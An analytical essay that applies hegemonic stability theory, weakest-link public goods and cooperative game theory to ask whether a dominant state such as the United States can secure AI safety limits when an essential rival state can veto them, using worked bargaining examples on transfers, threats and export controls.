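# Whether a Dominant State Can Secure International Safety Public Goods When One Essential State Can Veto Them

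## Dominant states and the supply of public goods

In international relations, hegemonic stability theory holds that open trade, stable finance and similar shared benefits are most likely to exist when a single dominant state (a "hegemon") has far more economic, technological or military power than any other, and either pays for those benefits itself or makes others contribute. Scholars developed the theory from the 1970s on, mainly to explain the world economy under Britain in the nineteenth century and under the United States after 1945. By the end of the 1980s, as Webb and Krasner wrote in *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989), it was American political scientists' most prominent approach to economic relations among the advanced capitalist countries.

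Safety can also be a public good. Every state benefits if nobody builds a particular dangerous technology, or if news of accidents spreads early. The limits on dangerous AI development that many people now propose may be public goods too. It is much less clear that a state's dominance is enough to secure goods like these. Some of them fail if one capable state stays out, however much the others contribute, which gives that state a veto even if no treaty grants it one.

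### Public goods and free riding

A public good is a benefit that no member of a group can be excluded from and that one member can enjoy without leaving less for the others. Defence is the usual example within a country. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied the idea to relations between countries, where the public consists of states. If NATO deters an attack, it protects the members that spent little as well as those that spent a lot.

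Suppose ten states border the same ocean and each could pay for one tsunami warning station. A station costs 3 and brings every state a benefit of 1. If all ten pay, each receives benefits worth 10 and gains 7 after paying for its station. A state that doesn't pay while the other nine do gains 9. Whatever the others do, paying costs a state 3 and brings it only 1 in return, so each state deciding alone keeps its money and no stations are built. Benefiting from the warnings while leaving others to pay is called free riding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that if everyone tries it, no one gets the benefit.

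In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson explained why larger groups have more trouble supplying public goods. In a group of ten identical members, each receives a tenth of what its own effort produces, but in a group of a million it receives only a millionth, as Olson (2008) explains in *collective action*. Olson argued that a small enough group can solve the problem by bargaining, because each member notices what the others do. Larger groups need what he called selective incentives, which reward or punish members according to whether they have contributed their share. Taxes work this way, as does a trade union's rule that only members may hold a job. States have no world government to tax them, but there are few of them, and on most questions only a handful matter.

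### The privileged group

Suppose instead that one of the ten states has a long, crowded coastline and values each station at 5. It gains 2 on every station it pays for, so it will pay for all ten by itself if it has to, and the other nine will get full warning without paying. Olson called such a group "privileged". The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property* uses the concept to explain why a single actor sometimes solves a shared problem.

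Let V be the value of a station to the whole group, F the fraction of V that goes to one member, and C the cost. That member will pay for the station alone if F × V is greater than C, or equivalently if F is greater than C/V. In the example, V is 14 (5 for the large state and 1 for each of the nine others) and C is 3. The large state builds the station because its F is 5/14, or about 0.36, which is greater than C/V at 3/14, or about 0.21.

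The large state also bears the entire cost in return for about 36% of the benefit, a pattern for which Olson coined the phrase "exploitation of the great by the small". And it builds too few stations for the group as a whole. If an eleventh station covered quieter waters and were worth half as much to everyone, the group would get 7 from it for a cost of 3. The large state would get only 2.5, so it would not build the station, and no other state would have a reason to. A privileged group therefore gets some of the good, but usually less than its members would choose together.

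Olson and Zeckhauser found the same pattern in a model of two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Each would buy some defence if it stood alone. Once they are allied, Big Atlantis buys more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so in the simplest version Little Atlantis spends nothing. NATO's figures for 1964 fit this loosely. The United States, whose economy was more than six times the size of West Germany's, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, while Denmark spent 3.3% and Luxembourg, the smallest member, spent 1.7%. But Portugal, the second smallest, spent 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser also allowed that in all-out war or extreme insecurity a state may not cut back at all when its ally does more, an exception that matters for safety goods. Britain, for example, kept up its own war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength on the allied side grew.

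### From Kindleberger to Gilpin

Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian at MIT, made the historical case for this argument in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of 1929 became so deep and long because no state was stabilising the world economy. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to goods that other countries were desperate to sell, make long-term loans abroad during downturns, and lend to banks in a crisis when nobody else would. Britain had done this until 1913. By 1929, in words quoted in Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". They identify the worst consequence as the banking crisis of 1931, which began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre, and spread unchecked to Berlin and then to London and New York.

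Kindleberger's stabiliser takes on a burden partly for the sake of the system. The political scientist Stephen Krasner instead sought an explanation based on self-interest. In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, Krasner (1976) argued that a state much larger and more advanced than its trading partners wants open trade because openness raises its income, and its growth too as long as its technological lead is increasing. Openness also adds to its political power, because a large and advanced economy loses least if trade stops, which makes its threats to stop trade more effective than any other state's.

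Krasner then checked the argument against six periods since 1820, using tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income and how far trade was concentrated in regional blocs. The argument explained three periods well (1820 to 1879, 1880 to 1900 and 1945 to 1960) but did not fully explain the other three. The interwar years were hard to explain because the United States came out of the First World War as the strongest economy in the world and then raised its tariffs in 1922 and 1930. Krasner doubted whether it was yet large enough to open the trading system, but he was clear that it hardly tried. A state can therefore have the capacity to lead without being willing to, as Kindleberger had argued.

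Robert Gilpin, whom Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, described as the theory's most powerful theoretical advocate, placed dominance within a longer cycle. A great war leaves one state dominant, and that state builds an order that suits its own preferences. It maintains the order partly by supplying public goods such as a stable currency and military protection. In time the costs of running the order exceed the returns, power shifts to other states, and a dissatisfied challenger brings on the next great war. On this view, dominance is temporary, and so are the order and public goods that depend on it.

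### Paying for the good and making others pay

These accounts reach the same conclusion through different mechanisms. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated a benevolent strand from a coercive one. In the benevolent strand, the dominant state supplies the good largely at its own expense and the smaller states free ride, as in the privileged group. In the coercive strand, the dominant state makes the smaller states contribute. In the warning station example, a small state that pays 3 for a station and gets 1 back is 2 worse off, so any penalty greater than 2 for not paying changes its decision. By imposing such a penalty, the dominant state uses one of Olson's selective incentives, much as a government does when it collects taxes.

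In Krasner's account, a dominant state uses both rewards and coercion. It can offer access to its large home market and to cheap exports. It can also withhold grants or undercut a weaker state in third-country markets. Against very weak states it can use force, though Krasner thought force an inefficient way to change another country's economic policy. Britain gave European farmers a reason to want open trade by abolishing its grain tariffs in 1846, but it forced India into the world economy.

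American treatment of Britain in the 1940s is an example of pressure short of force. The United States wanted to end Britain's system of imperial preference, under which countries of the empire gave each other's goods better terms than outsiders got. Keohane recounts that during the war and just after it, the United States controlled the level of British financial reserves and increased its own control of Middle Eastern oil. Both steps made Britain more dependent on American goodwill and so made American plans harder to resist. Britain accepted the new arrangements for trade and money, though some of those who agreed to them thought them a necessary sacrifice. The case shows that coercion can produce an agreement that looks voluntary on paper, but the coercion depended heavily on Britain's weakness at the time.

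### Can others do without a leader?

Snidal's main objection was that the theory relies on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the issue involves a public good. The second is that states cannot act collectively, so nobody will provide the good if the leader does not. If states can act collectively, the decline of a dominant state can even improve both the supply of the good and how states share the burden of providing it.

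The warning stations show how such a result is possible. If the large state shrinks and two of its neighbours grow until each of the three values a station at 2.5, none of them will pay 3 for one alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays 1 per station, and they will build the first ten. They will also build the eleventh, which the single leader had refused, because it is worth 1.25 to each of them. The three states then have more warning than before, and none of them pays the full cost.

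The argument is weakest in assuming that the states will agree to split the cost. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a subgroup that would gain by paying for everybody has a collective action problem of its own, and resentment of the free riders outside it may make that problem harder. *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (Hovi and Rasch, 1986) accepts that cooperation can outlive dominance, but finds Snidal's defence of the claim ill-founded and offers a different model to support it. Snidal's conclusion seems stronger than his argument for it, but it is only a claim about what may happen, and three states that could share a cost may still spend years arguing over the shares.

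Keohane's answer to that difficulty was that governments negotiate over trade, money and energy year after year, mostly with the same partners, whereas free riding wins if states meet only once. Suppose the stations need the same payment from the ten identical states every year. A state that skips a payment gains 2 in that year, but if the others stop paying in response, it loses 7 in every year that follows. A government that cares about the future will pay. The threat is not fully credible, however, because stopping would also hurt the other nine, each of which would give up the 6 it would still have had with one free rider. Keohane also relied on international regimes, by which he meant the shared principles, rules and procedures that states come to expect of one another. Regimes help governments see who is complying and make a good reputation worth having. They are also easier to maintain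 than to create, so a dominant state may be needed to set one up but not to keep it going. A few strong states that watch each other closely can take over much of the dominant state's work.

Two features of this argument limit how far it applies to safety. First, many of the institutions Keohane studied could shut out states that refused to join. Only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, and countries that rejected the rules of the postwar trade agreement could lose its tariff benefits. But no state can be shut out of a world without some dangerous technology, even if it opposed a ban, so any reward for joining has to come from somewhere else. Second, Keohane explicitly said that regimes depend on common or complementary interests. His theory explains how states that want roughly the same thing manage to get it, but it is much less useful when one state would rather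 have the technology.

### Compute as an instrument of dominance

A dominant state that cannot withhold the good itself needs something else it can withhold. In AI the obvious candidate is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Krasner judged economic power by who suffers more when trade stops, and the trade in these chips is unusually lopsided.

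Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips, and other American firms such as AMD and Google design competing ones. Nvidia does not manufacture its chips and relies chiefly on TSMC, in Taiwan, to make them. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. For the finest patterns it uses extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. South Korean firms make much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. American companies provide most of the design software, and American and Japanese companies provide a large part of the other factory equipment. Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers can perform them and a buyer who loses access cannot soon find or build a replacement.

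An export control is a legal rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department writes most such rules for commercial technology. A rule may cover every chip above a certain performance, or it may name particular buyers or countries. Some American rules also apply to goods that foreign factories produce with American tools or software, so they can bind a manufacturer in Taiwan. Since October 2022, the United States has used such rules to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

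A government can use an export control to deny another state an ability, whether or not that state agrees to anything. It can also use the control to coerce, by offering to lift it in return for agreement. Access to chips can even serve as a reward for states that join an arrangement, which is closer to the benevolent strand of the theory. However, the United States does not hold every chokepoint. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and the Japanese government decides on those of its own toolmakers. American power over compute therefore depends in part on the cooperation of a few allies, which is closer to Snidal's small group than to Kindleberger's single stabiliser.

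### When payment is not enough

Most of this literature is about who will bear the cost of public goods. Theorists of hegemony disagree over whether one state or several will bear it, and how willingly, but they generally assume that once somebody does, the good will exist. This assumption causes few problems for open trade, because trade can be open in part of the world and closed in the rest. Around 1860, Britain's share of world trade was twice that of France, the next largest, but Britain could neither entice nor compel the United States to give up its tariffs. Free trade still spread among the countries that Britain could influence, so the American refusal only made the open area smaller.

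Now suppose that the worst tsunamis start off the coast of one of the ten states, and that only a station in its waters would detect them in time. If the coastal state refuses the station, nobody gets the warning, whether the large state values the station at 5 or at 50, and even if it offers to pay the whole cost. The large state is still willing to pay if F × V > C, but its willingness is no longer enough to get the station built. Economists distinguish goods that depend on the largest single contribution from goods that depend on the smallest, but Olson's concept of a privileged group doesn't account for a member whose part nobody else can perform.

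Kindleberger came closer to this problem than most later theorists. In 1973 he listed several bad futures, including one in which the United States and Europe neither led nor followed, "each retaining a veto" and neither seeking to secure a positive programme. Later theory discussed the leader's decline at length but seldom considered a leader still at the height of its power that offers to pay for everything and meets a refusal it cannot work around.

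## What makes a state essential

Whether one state's refusal matters depends on how the contributions of different states combine. In the standard theory of public goods, contributions add up, so one state can make up for another that gives less. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described best-shot goods, where the largest single contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets, and weakest-link goods, where the smallest does. For example, if several villages each maintain a stretch of the same river embankment, the flood comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

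### Sum, best shot, weakest link and threshold

Suppose three states contribute 9, 6 and 1 units of effort. The group gets 16 if contributions add up, 9 if the good is best-shot, and 1 if it is weakest-link. If the strongest state raises its contribution from 9 to 20, the sum rises to 27 and the best shot to 20, but the weakest link stays at 1.

Other goods appear only once contributions reach a threshold. If the threshold is 15, the original contributions of 9, 6 and 1 meet it with a total of 16. The smallest contributor could drop out without harm, since 9 and 6 make 15, but if the middle state drops out, the remaining 10 is too little. Here the strongest state can remove the middle state's veto by contributing 20, which meets the threshold alone. Many treaties instead have a membership threshold and take effect only when enough states have joined. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) explains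 such rules as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to relations between states in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). According to a review by Anomaly (2009), Barrett arranges global public goods along a spectrum, from defence against asteroids, which a single country with the right missile could provide for everybody, to the eradication of polio, which needs every country. The ozone layer and the climate lie in between, because most large emitters have to act but Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a difference. Barrett's table, reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), also includes two types that fit less easily on the spectrum. Mutual restraint covers goods that exist because states refrain from doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Coordination covers shared standards, such as those for oil tankers,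 which enough states have to adopt.

A strong state can sometimes help a weak link. In the example, the strongest state could spend 4 of its 9 units on the weakest state's behalf. The contributions would then be 5, 6 and 5, and the level of the good would rise from 1 to 5. Smallpox eradication worked roughly like this. Barrett (2007) points out in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries could not eliminate the disease by themselves, so success depended on help from the rest. The money was hard to raise, even though the benefits of eradication were more than 400 times the costs. Such help does little, however, when a state has the means to contribute but refuses.

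Weakest-link goods have the advantage of leaving little room for free riding. A player who holds back under the weakest-link rule lowers the good for everyone, itself included, whereas under the best-shot rule each player can hope that somebody else will make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. This is encouraging if every state wants the good and is only tempted to save money, but much less so if one state prefers the outcome the others want to prevent. That state isn't free riding, since its refusal leaves it with no good to enjoy.

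### The definition

An essential state corresponds to a veto player in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can achieve together. Each possible group, or coalition, S has a worth v(S), and a player is a veto player if v(S) = 0 for every coalition S that leaves it out. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) gives this definition both for games that coalitions simply win or lose and for games in which they can achieve more or less. *Necessary players and values* (2024) calls such a player a "necessary player".

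A state is essential to a safety good if it is a veto player, meaning that v(S) = 0 for every group of states S that excludes it. Here v(S) is the value of the good that the states in S can supply by any means open to them, including force and export controls. If the other states could make a refusing state harmless, they could supply the good without it, and it would not be essential.

To test whether a state is essential, it is enough to check whether all the other states together could supply the good, as long as extra members never make a coalition worse at supplying it. If they could not, no smaller group of them could either.

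The warning stations show that being essential is different from being dominant. The coastal state with the only useful site is essential, and the large state is not. If the large state withdrew, the remaining nine would still get a benefit of 9 from a station that costs 3, and they could share the cost. The coastal state may be poor and weak by every ordinary measure. It also need not be able to supply the good alone, since being essential only means that the others cannot supply it without that state.

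There can be more than one essential state. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) defines a veto game by a set T of players, where any coalition missing a member of T is worth nothing. If only two rival states can build a dangerous technology, and each could build it alone, both are in T. The dominant state is usually in T as well, because a state with more technological power than any other can normally build whatever the limits forbid.

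### Legal vetoes, damage and chokepoints

A state can have the legal power to block a treaty without the power to block the good the treaty is meant to provide. More than two decades after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature, it was still not in force because eight key states, including the United States and China, had not ratified it. Yet Kimball, in *Revitalizing Diplomatic Efforts to Advance CTBT Entry into Force*, credits the treaty with a global norm against testing, and the world has had much of the treaty's benefit without its becoming binding law. Conversely, a state with no seat at the negotiations can veto the good in practice if its laboratories can do what the treaty forbids.

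The power to do damage does not by itself make a state essential. A state with nuclear missiles but no prospect of building advanced AI could threaten terrible harm if others agreed to limit AI development, and might even frighten them out of agreeing. But if they went ahead, its absence from the agreement would not lead to a dangerous AI system being built. When a public good consists of restraint, the relevant ability is the ability to do what the others are giving up.

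A state that controls a chokepoint has a veto over the good only if there is no other way to secure it. Suppose the United States could keep a rival from building a dangerous AI system either through an embargo on chipmaking machines, which would work only if the Netherlands joined, or through an agreement with the rival. The United States and the Netherlands would then have some worth as a coalition without the rival, and the United States and the rival would have some worth without the Netherlands, so neither the Netherlands nor the rival is essential. The Dutch government can veto the embargo, but the embargo is only one of two routes to the good. If the embargo could not stop the rival even with Dutch help, every coalition without the rival would be worth nothing, and the rival would be essential whatever the Dutch did.

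### Which AI safety measures one state can stop

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) is the fullest attempt to treat AI safety as a public good. The report, by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Concordia AI in Beijing, the University of Oxford and other institutions, matches parts of AI safety to three of the types: aggregate effort (Barrett's name for the sum), weakest link and single best shot. It doesn't sort individual measures in detail, so the main ones are sorted roughly below, with the threshold and mutual restraint added. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the system.

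| Measure | How contributions combine | Reason | Can one capable state stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Best shot | Everyone can use a discovery once its finders publish it | No, if others have able researchers |
| Testing standards | Threshold at first, then nearer to weakest link | A standard is worth adopting once enough large developers use it, but developers can move to places that ignore it | It can weaken the standard but not stop others from using it |
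| Incident warnings | Sum | Each state that reports adds to what all the others know | Only for accidents that it alone knows about |
| Defences against misuse | Best shot to invent, then each state's own effort | One country can develop a vaccine or a software patch, and the others protect themselves by using it | No |
| Security of model weights | Weakest link among those who hold the same model or an equally dangerous one | A thief needs only one copy | Yes, if it holds such a model |
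| Limits on dangerous development | Mutual restraint, which acts as a weakest link among the states able to break the limits | One project can create the danger that the others gave up | Yes |

On research, the report gives formal verification as an example of a best-shot good. It means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended, and a breakthrough anywhere could be useful everywhere. In 2016, AI Impacts similarly compared the technical problems of controlling a superhuman AI to asteroid defence, but only on the assumption that states were not racing each other. A leading state has also shared such a good with its main rival before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that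 prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing other secrets, and each side was safer if the other had no accidents.

Testing standards are harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues treat their development as an aggregate effort and compare it to the regulation of gases that damage the ozone layer, which needed both producing and consuming countries. But they also worry about "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to countries with looser rules. The more easily developers can move, the less protection the well-regulated countries provide together, and the closer the standard comes to being a weakest-link good. A dominant state can limit this flight by keeping untested systems out of its own market. That puts strong pressure on companies that want to sell there, but none on military laboratories.

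*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the benefit of incident warnings depends on who takes part and on whether the scheme covers the activities that create the hazard. Ten states that report their accidents learn more than five do. But the most useful warning may concern an accident that only one government knows about, and that government is essential for that warning, as the coastal state was for the worst tsunamis.

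Barrett's table lists securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link good, and securing model weights is very similar. One difference in the dominant state's favour is that it can decide how many copies of its own models exist and who holds them. But it can't decide this for a foreign developer, and if that developer publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model, good security elsewhere protects very little.

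Limits on dangerous development remain the measure most exposed to a veto. In Barrett's scheme, mutual restraint needs an agreement that is hard to enforce but requires no financing or cost sharing, presumably because doing nothing requires little spending. That seems too optimistic for AI, because a state that expects military or economic gains from the forbidden systems gives up a great deal by not building them and may want something in return.

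### Doubts about the public-good label

Blomquist and colleagues are cautious about calling AI safety a public good. Their main doubt concerns what they call the safety-capability paradox. Work that makes AI systems safer often makes them more capable too, or requires very capable systems. Better tools for understanding why a model behaves as it does may help its overseers, but may also help its developers build a stronger one. A state that leads in AI then has a reason to keep the tools secret, and a good that its owner can keep from others is not public. They think that monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be separated fairly clearly from capabilities. Research on aligning advanced systems with human intentions, or on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, is much harder to separate.

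Bucknall and colleagues considered the same problem for two rivals deciding whether to cooperate. A joint project could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or let one side plant a flaw in the other's systems. They judged that work on verification (ways to check what another party is doing with AI) and on shared protocols might be suitable for cooperation despite these risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It compares these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for customers.

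These doubts apply more to the tools of safety than to safety itself. If no one builds a system that could escape human control, every country benefits, including one that kept its research secret. Blomquist and colleagues accept this, and say that competition over the tools doesn't necessarily make the underlying good less public. But the competition does affect who can supply that good. If the leading state would give away its lead by sharing its best safety methods, it may withhold them, which would make research less like a best-shot good than the table suggests.

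They also doubt whether the label is politically wise. A few companies and governments create most of the risk, and describing safety as everybody's responsibility may let them off too lightly. Developing countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their own use of AI, as they feared emissions limits would slow their industrial growth. Companies may spend less on safety research if everyone expects them to give away the results. The worry about responsibility is a good one, but the definition of an essential state partly addresses it. For limits on development, the definition covers the few governments whose restraint the good depends on and places no comparable demand on the rest.

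In a review, Anomaly accuses Barrett of stretching the concept of a global public good by suggesting that it could include bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Anomaly replies that many people have no settled opinion on these technologies or might want them, and that an outcome can be desirable according to some moral theory without being one that people collectively desire. The objection has some force for AI. A government that thinks the risks are small will see a limit on AI development as a sacrifice with almost no benefit, and may suspect that the dominant state is protecting its lead. The reduction in risk is public, but an essential state may honestly disagree about whether it justifies the restraint.

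### The argument in five premises

In AI, the dominant state is the United States, and most writers have China in mind as a possible veto holder. The argument against relying on dominance has the same form for any pair of states and any safety good that consists of restraint.

1. The good requires restraint by every state that is able to defeat it.
2. The state in question is able to defeat it.
3. The dominant state cannot remove that ability in time.
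4. The dominant state cannot obtain the other state's consent at a price it would pay.
5. No substitute good would do.

If all five are true, the dominant state cannot secure the good, however rich or advanced it is. To "defeat" the good means to bring back the danger while every other state keeps to the limits. "In time" means before the essential state does this. The "price" is everything the dominant state would have to give up to get the essential state's agreement, including money, access to technology, concessions in other disputes and whatever it would lose by carrying out its threats. A "substitute" is another source of safety, such as better defences, that would protect the world about as well without depending on the same state.

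Premises 1 to 3 establish that the state is essential. They don't show that dominance fails, because an essential state can still agree. It may share the fear of the technology, accept a payment, or give in to pressure. Premise 4 rules out these possibilities, and premise 5 rules out doing without the good.

Anyone who thinks dominance is enough has to reject at least one premise. A government that uses export controls to keep a rival from training dangerous systems is betting that premise 3 is false. One that offers to lift the controls in return for a treaty is betting against premise 4, and one that spends money on defences against AI-assisted attacks is betting against premise 5. A government can make several of these bets at once, but they can conflict. For instance, it can't offer to lift its controls if it has sworn never to lift them.

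### How far restraint by everyone is necessary

Premise 1 assumes that the good is all or nothing, although it sounds almost true by definition. Suppose four states each run one advanced AI project, and each project has an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If three states stop and the fourth carries on, the chance falls to 10%, a reduction of about 71%. The fourth state is therefore important but far from essential.

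Now suppose that each project has a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe. With all four running, catastrophe is almost certain. Stopping three of them lowers the risk by only about 5%, to 95%. The fourth state is therefore essential for most practical purposes, even though v(S) without it is slightly above zero. So people who disagree about whether a holdout has a veto may be disagreeing about how dangerous a single project is.

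The calculation treats the projects' risks as independent, which they probably aren't. A holdout with no competitors left might slow down and take more care, so the other three states' restraint would reduce the risk by more than the calculated amount. It might also hire their unemployed researchers and gain a decisive military advantage, which would be a different kind of danger. And if it published a model with a harmful ability, that ability could spread around the world and undo most of what the others achieved. Premise 1 therefore holds best for limits on systems that are dangerous wherever they are built, and much less well for measures that reduce the total number of risky projects.

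A state can also be essential for a pause in AI development but not for safety research. Suppose it has large data centres and capable engineers, but only a few of the world's safety researchers. The pause fails if this state refuses to take part, but the others can still complete the research without it. Whether a state is essential therefore depends on the good, and a dominant state that cannot secure the pause may still be able to secure the research.

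A research result protects the world only if the people who build dangerous systems use it. Suppose American researchers find a reliable way to keep advanced AI under human control. The discovery is a best-shot good, but its use by every capable developer is a weakest-link good, so the refusing state could still veto adoption. It would have much less reason to do so than to veto a pause, because a government may give up nothing it values by rejecting a pause but puts its own country at risk first by rejecting a cheap and effective safety method. The Soviet Union, for example, had the same interest as the United States in preventing unauthorised launches. If the method is expensive or makes systems less capable, however, a state that is racing to catch up may decide to go without it.

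Timing also matters to premise 1, because a state that cannot defeat the limits today may be able to in a few years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. Its *Summary* (2026) suggests that a short halt could be purely domestic if the United States were confident that other powers' technology did not yet pose a threat. It adds that the United States could later use its own halt as leverage for a global one.

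Suppose a rival needs two more years to reach the level of AI that the limits forbid. Nothing it does during a one-year halt can bring back the danger, but a five-year halt would fail in the third year without its restraint. The rival is therefore essential only to the longer halt and has a veto only over that proposal, so premise 1 has no definite meaning until the proposal specifies how long the halt would last.

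The number of essential states can also change. If the compute needed to build a forbidden system halves every year, a state that can obtain only an eighth of it today will be able to build one in three years. Unless the other states can slow the spread of the technology, the set T grows, and a limit that two governments could once have guaranteed comes to require restraint from five or six. A domestic halt delays this growth, but it also uses up the dominant state's lead, since the rival can keep working. If the dominant state has not obtained the rival's agreement by the time its lead runs out, the rival will have acquired a veto and the dominant state will need its consent.

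## How a veto changes the bargain

When a rival has a veto, the dominant state has to bargain for the rival's consent. The result depends on how much the two states gain from an agreement and on what each gets without one (its outside option). Being richer or stronger helps the dominant state only if it changes those gains or either state's outside option.

### Two essential states and the rest

In game theory, one standard way to divide what a group gains by working together is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If states join an agreement one at a time, each can be credited with whatever its arrival adds to what the members can achieve. A state's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of arrival.

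Suppose an agreement would produce a total gain of 60, but only if two essential states both join, and the other states add nothing. A state's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the states could join. Each essential state joins after the other in half of those orders and adds 60 when it does, so its Shapley value is 30. The other states get nothing, however many there are. The split stays equal even if one essential state has ten times the economy of the other, because neither can produce any of the gain alone.

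The other is the core, the set of divisions that no group of states could improve on by leaving to make its own agreement. The two essential states could leave and keep the whole 60, so the others get nothing in the core either. But the core includes every way of dividing the 60 between the two, even one that gives everything to one of them, since neither could get anything by leaving alone. The whole 60 is therefore open to bargaining between them, and the Shapley value is the equal split.

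The weaker state does much worse if another state can replace it. In the tsunami example, suppose two coastal states each have a site that would detect the worst waves, and the large state needs only one. In the core, the large state now keeps the whole 60, because if one coastal state asked for more than its costs, the large state could go to the other. The Shapley value gives the large state 40, which is still more than it got before, and each coastal state 10. The large state would therefore gain more from finding a second site than from getting richer.

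These calculations leave out what the good is worth to the other states. Those states could add to the gain by helping to pay for the good, but each has an incentive to free ride because it would benefit even if it paid nothing.

### The price of consent

Suppose limits on a dangerous technology are worth 100 to the dominant state and 20 to the essential state. Taking part costs the dominant state 10 and the essential state 50, because the essential state expected large economic and military gains from the technology. Without a transfer, the dominant state would gain 90 from the agreement and the essential state would lose 30. The essential state therefore needs a transfer of at least 30, and the dominant state can pay up to 90. If they split the total gain of 60 equally, as under the Shapley value, the transfer is 60 and each state ends up 30 better off.

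Premise 4 of the argument, that the dominant state cannot obtain consent at a price it would pay, is false in this example. The veto makes the good expensive, but the dominant state can still obtain it. If the limits were worth only 35 to the dominant state, however, it could pay at most 25, and no transfer would satisfy both states.

A dominant state that values the good more also pays more for it. If the limits were worth 200 to it, an equal split of the total gain of 160 would require it to transfer 110 to the essential state. Greater wealth may make the transfer easier to afford, but the essential state has no reason to accept less. Unlike the large state in Olson's privileged group, the dominant state also has to pay another state to take part.

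The equal split is an assumption. If the dominant state could make a single final offer, it would offer slightly more than 30 and keep almost the entire gain. If the essential state could make the final offer, it would ask for almost 90. But a final offer works only if the state making it would really walk away, and the dominant state would give up a gain of 90 by doing so.

### What a threat is worth

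The dominant state could also threaten to punish a refusal, such as with trade restrictions. Suppose the punishment would cost the essential state 25 and the dominant state 15, and both believe the dominant state would carry it out. Refusal would then leave the essential state at −25 and the dominant state at −15, so the essential state would accept a payment as low as 5 and the dominant state would pay up to 105.

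Agreement still brings the two states a total of 60, but failure would now leave them with a combined loss of 40, so agreement is worth 100 more than failure. They split this gain equally. Each ends up 50 above its outside option, which gives the dominant state 35 and the essential state 25. This requires a transfer of 55, so threatening the essential state with a loss of 25 saves the dominant state only 5.

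With an equal split, the transfer falls by half the difference between the harm to the target and the harm to the sender:

transfer = 60 − (25 − 15) / 2 = 55

If the essential state can retaliate and raise the dominant state's harm to 25, the transfer goes back to 60 and the dominant state gains nothing from the threat. If retaliation does even more damage, the dominant state is worse off than if it had made no threat. Even a threat that did the dominant state no harm would save it only 12.5.

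To get consent without paying for it, the dominant state would need a punishment that harms the essential state by 120 more than it harms the dominant state. At the same ratio of harms, that punishment would do 300 of damage to the essential state and 180 to the dominant state, twice what the dominant state gains from the good. The essential state probably wouldn't believe such a threat. A smaller threat is also hard to believe, because once the essential state has refused, carrying out the punishment does 15 of damage to the dominant state and doesn't secure the good. A government may still carry it out to protect its reputation in later disputes.

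Threats save the dominant state more if it can make the final offer. It could then offer slightly more than 5 instead of slightly more than 30, saving the full 25. The effect of a threat on the price therefore depends on both the damage it would do and which state can hold out longer.

### Unable or unwilling

The example assumes that the essential state could take part but would rather not. A state may instead want the good but lack the means to do its share, as some countries did with smallpox eradication. Suppose a poor state values better security for dangerous materials at 20, and the necessary equipment costs 15, but it can spend only 5. A gift of 10 would let it buy the equipment, and the donor would not need to attach conditions because the state already wants to buy it.

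Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, considered whether to give money or help in kind, which here would mean supplying the equipment. Lower costs can also help. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, found that in a model where players don't know each other's costs, lowering just one player's likely costs benefits everybody.

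An unconditional gift doesn't change an unwilling state's decision. If the dominant state gives the essential state 60 whether or not it takes part, the essential state ends up with 60 if it refuses and 30 if it takes part, so it still refuses. To change the decision, the transfer must be conditional on the essential state's restraint and exceed the 30 it gains by refusing. Help in kind is also limited, because a donor can install a lock in another state's laboratory but can't exercise restraint on that state's behalf.

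In-kind help can still make refusal less attractive. If the dominant state provided safe AI services that replaced half of what the essential state gave up by taking part, the essential state's cost would fall from 50 to 25. It would then need a payment of only 5.

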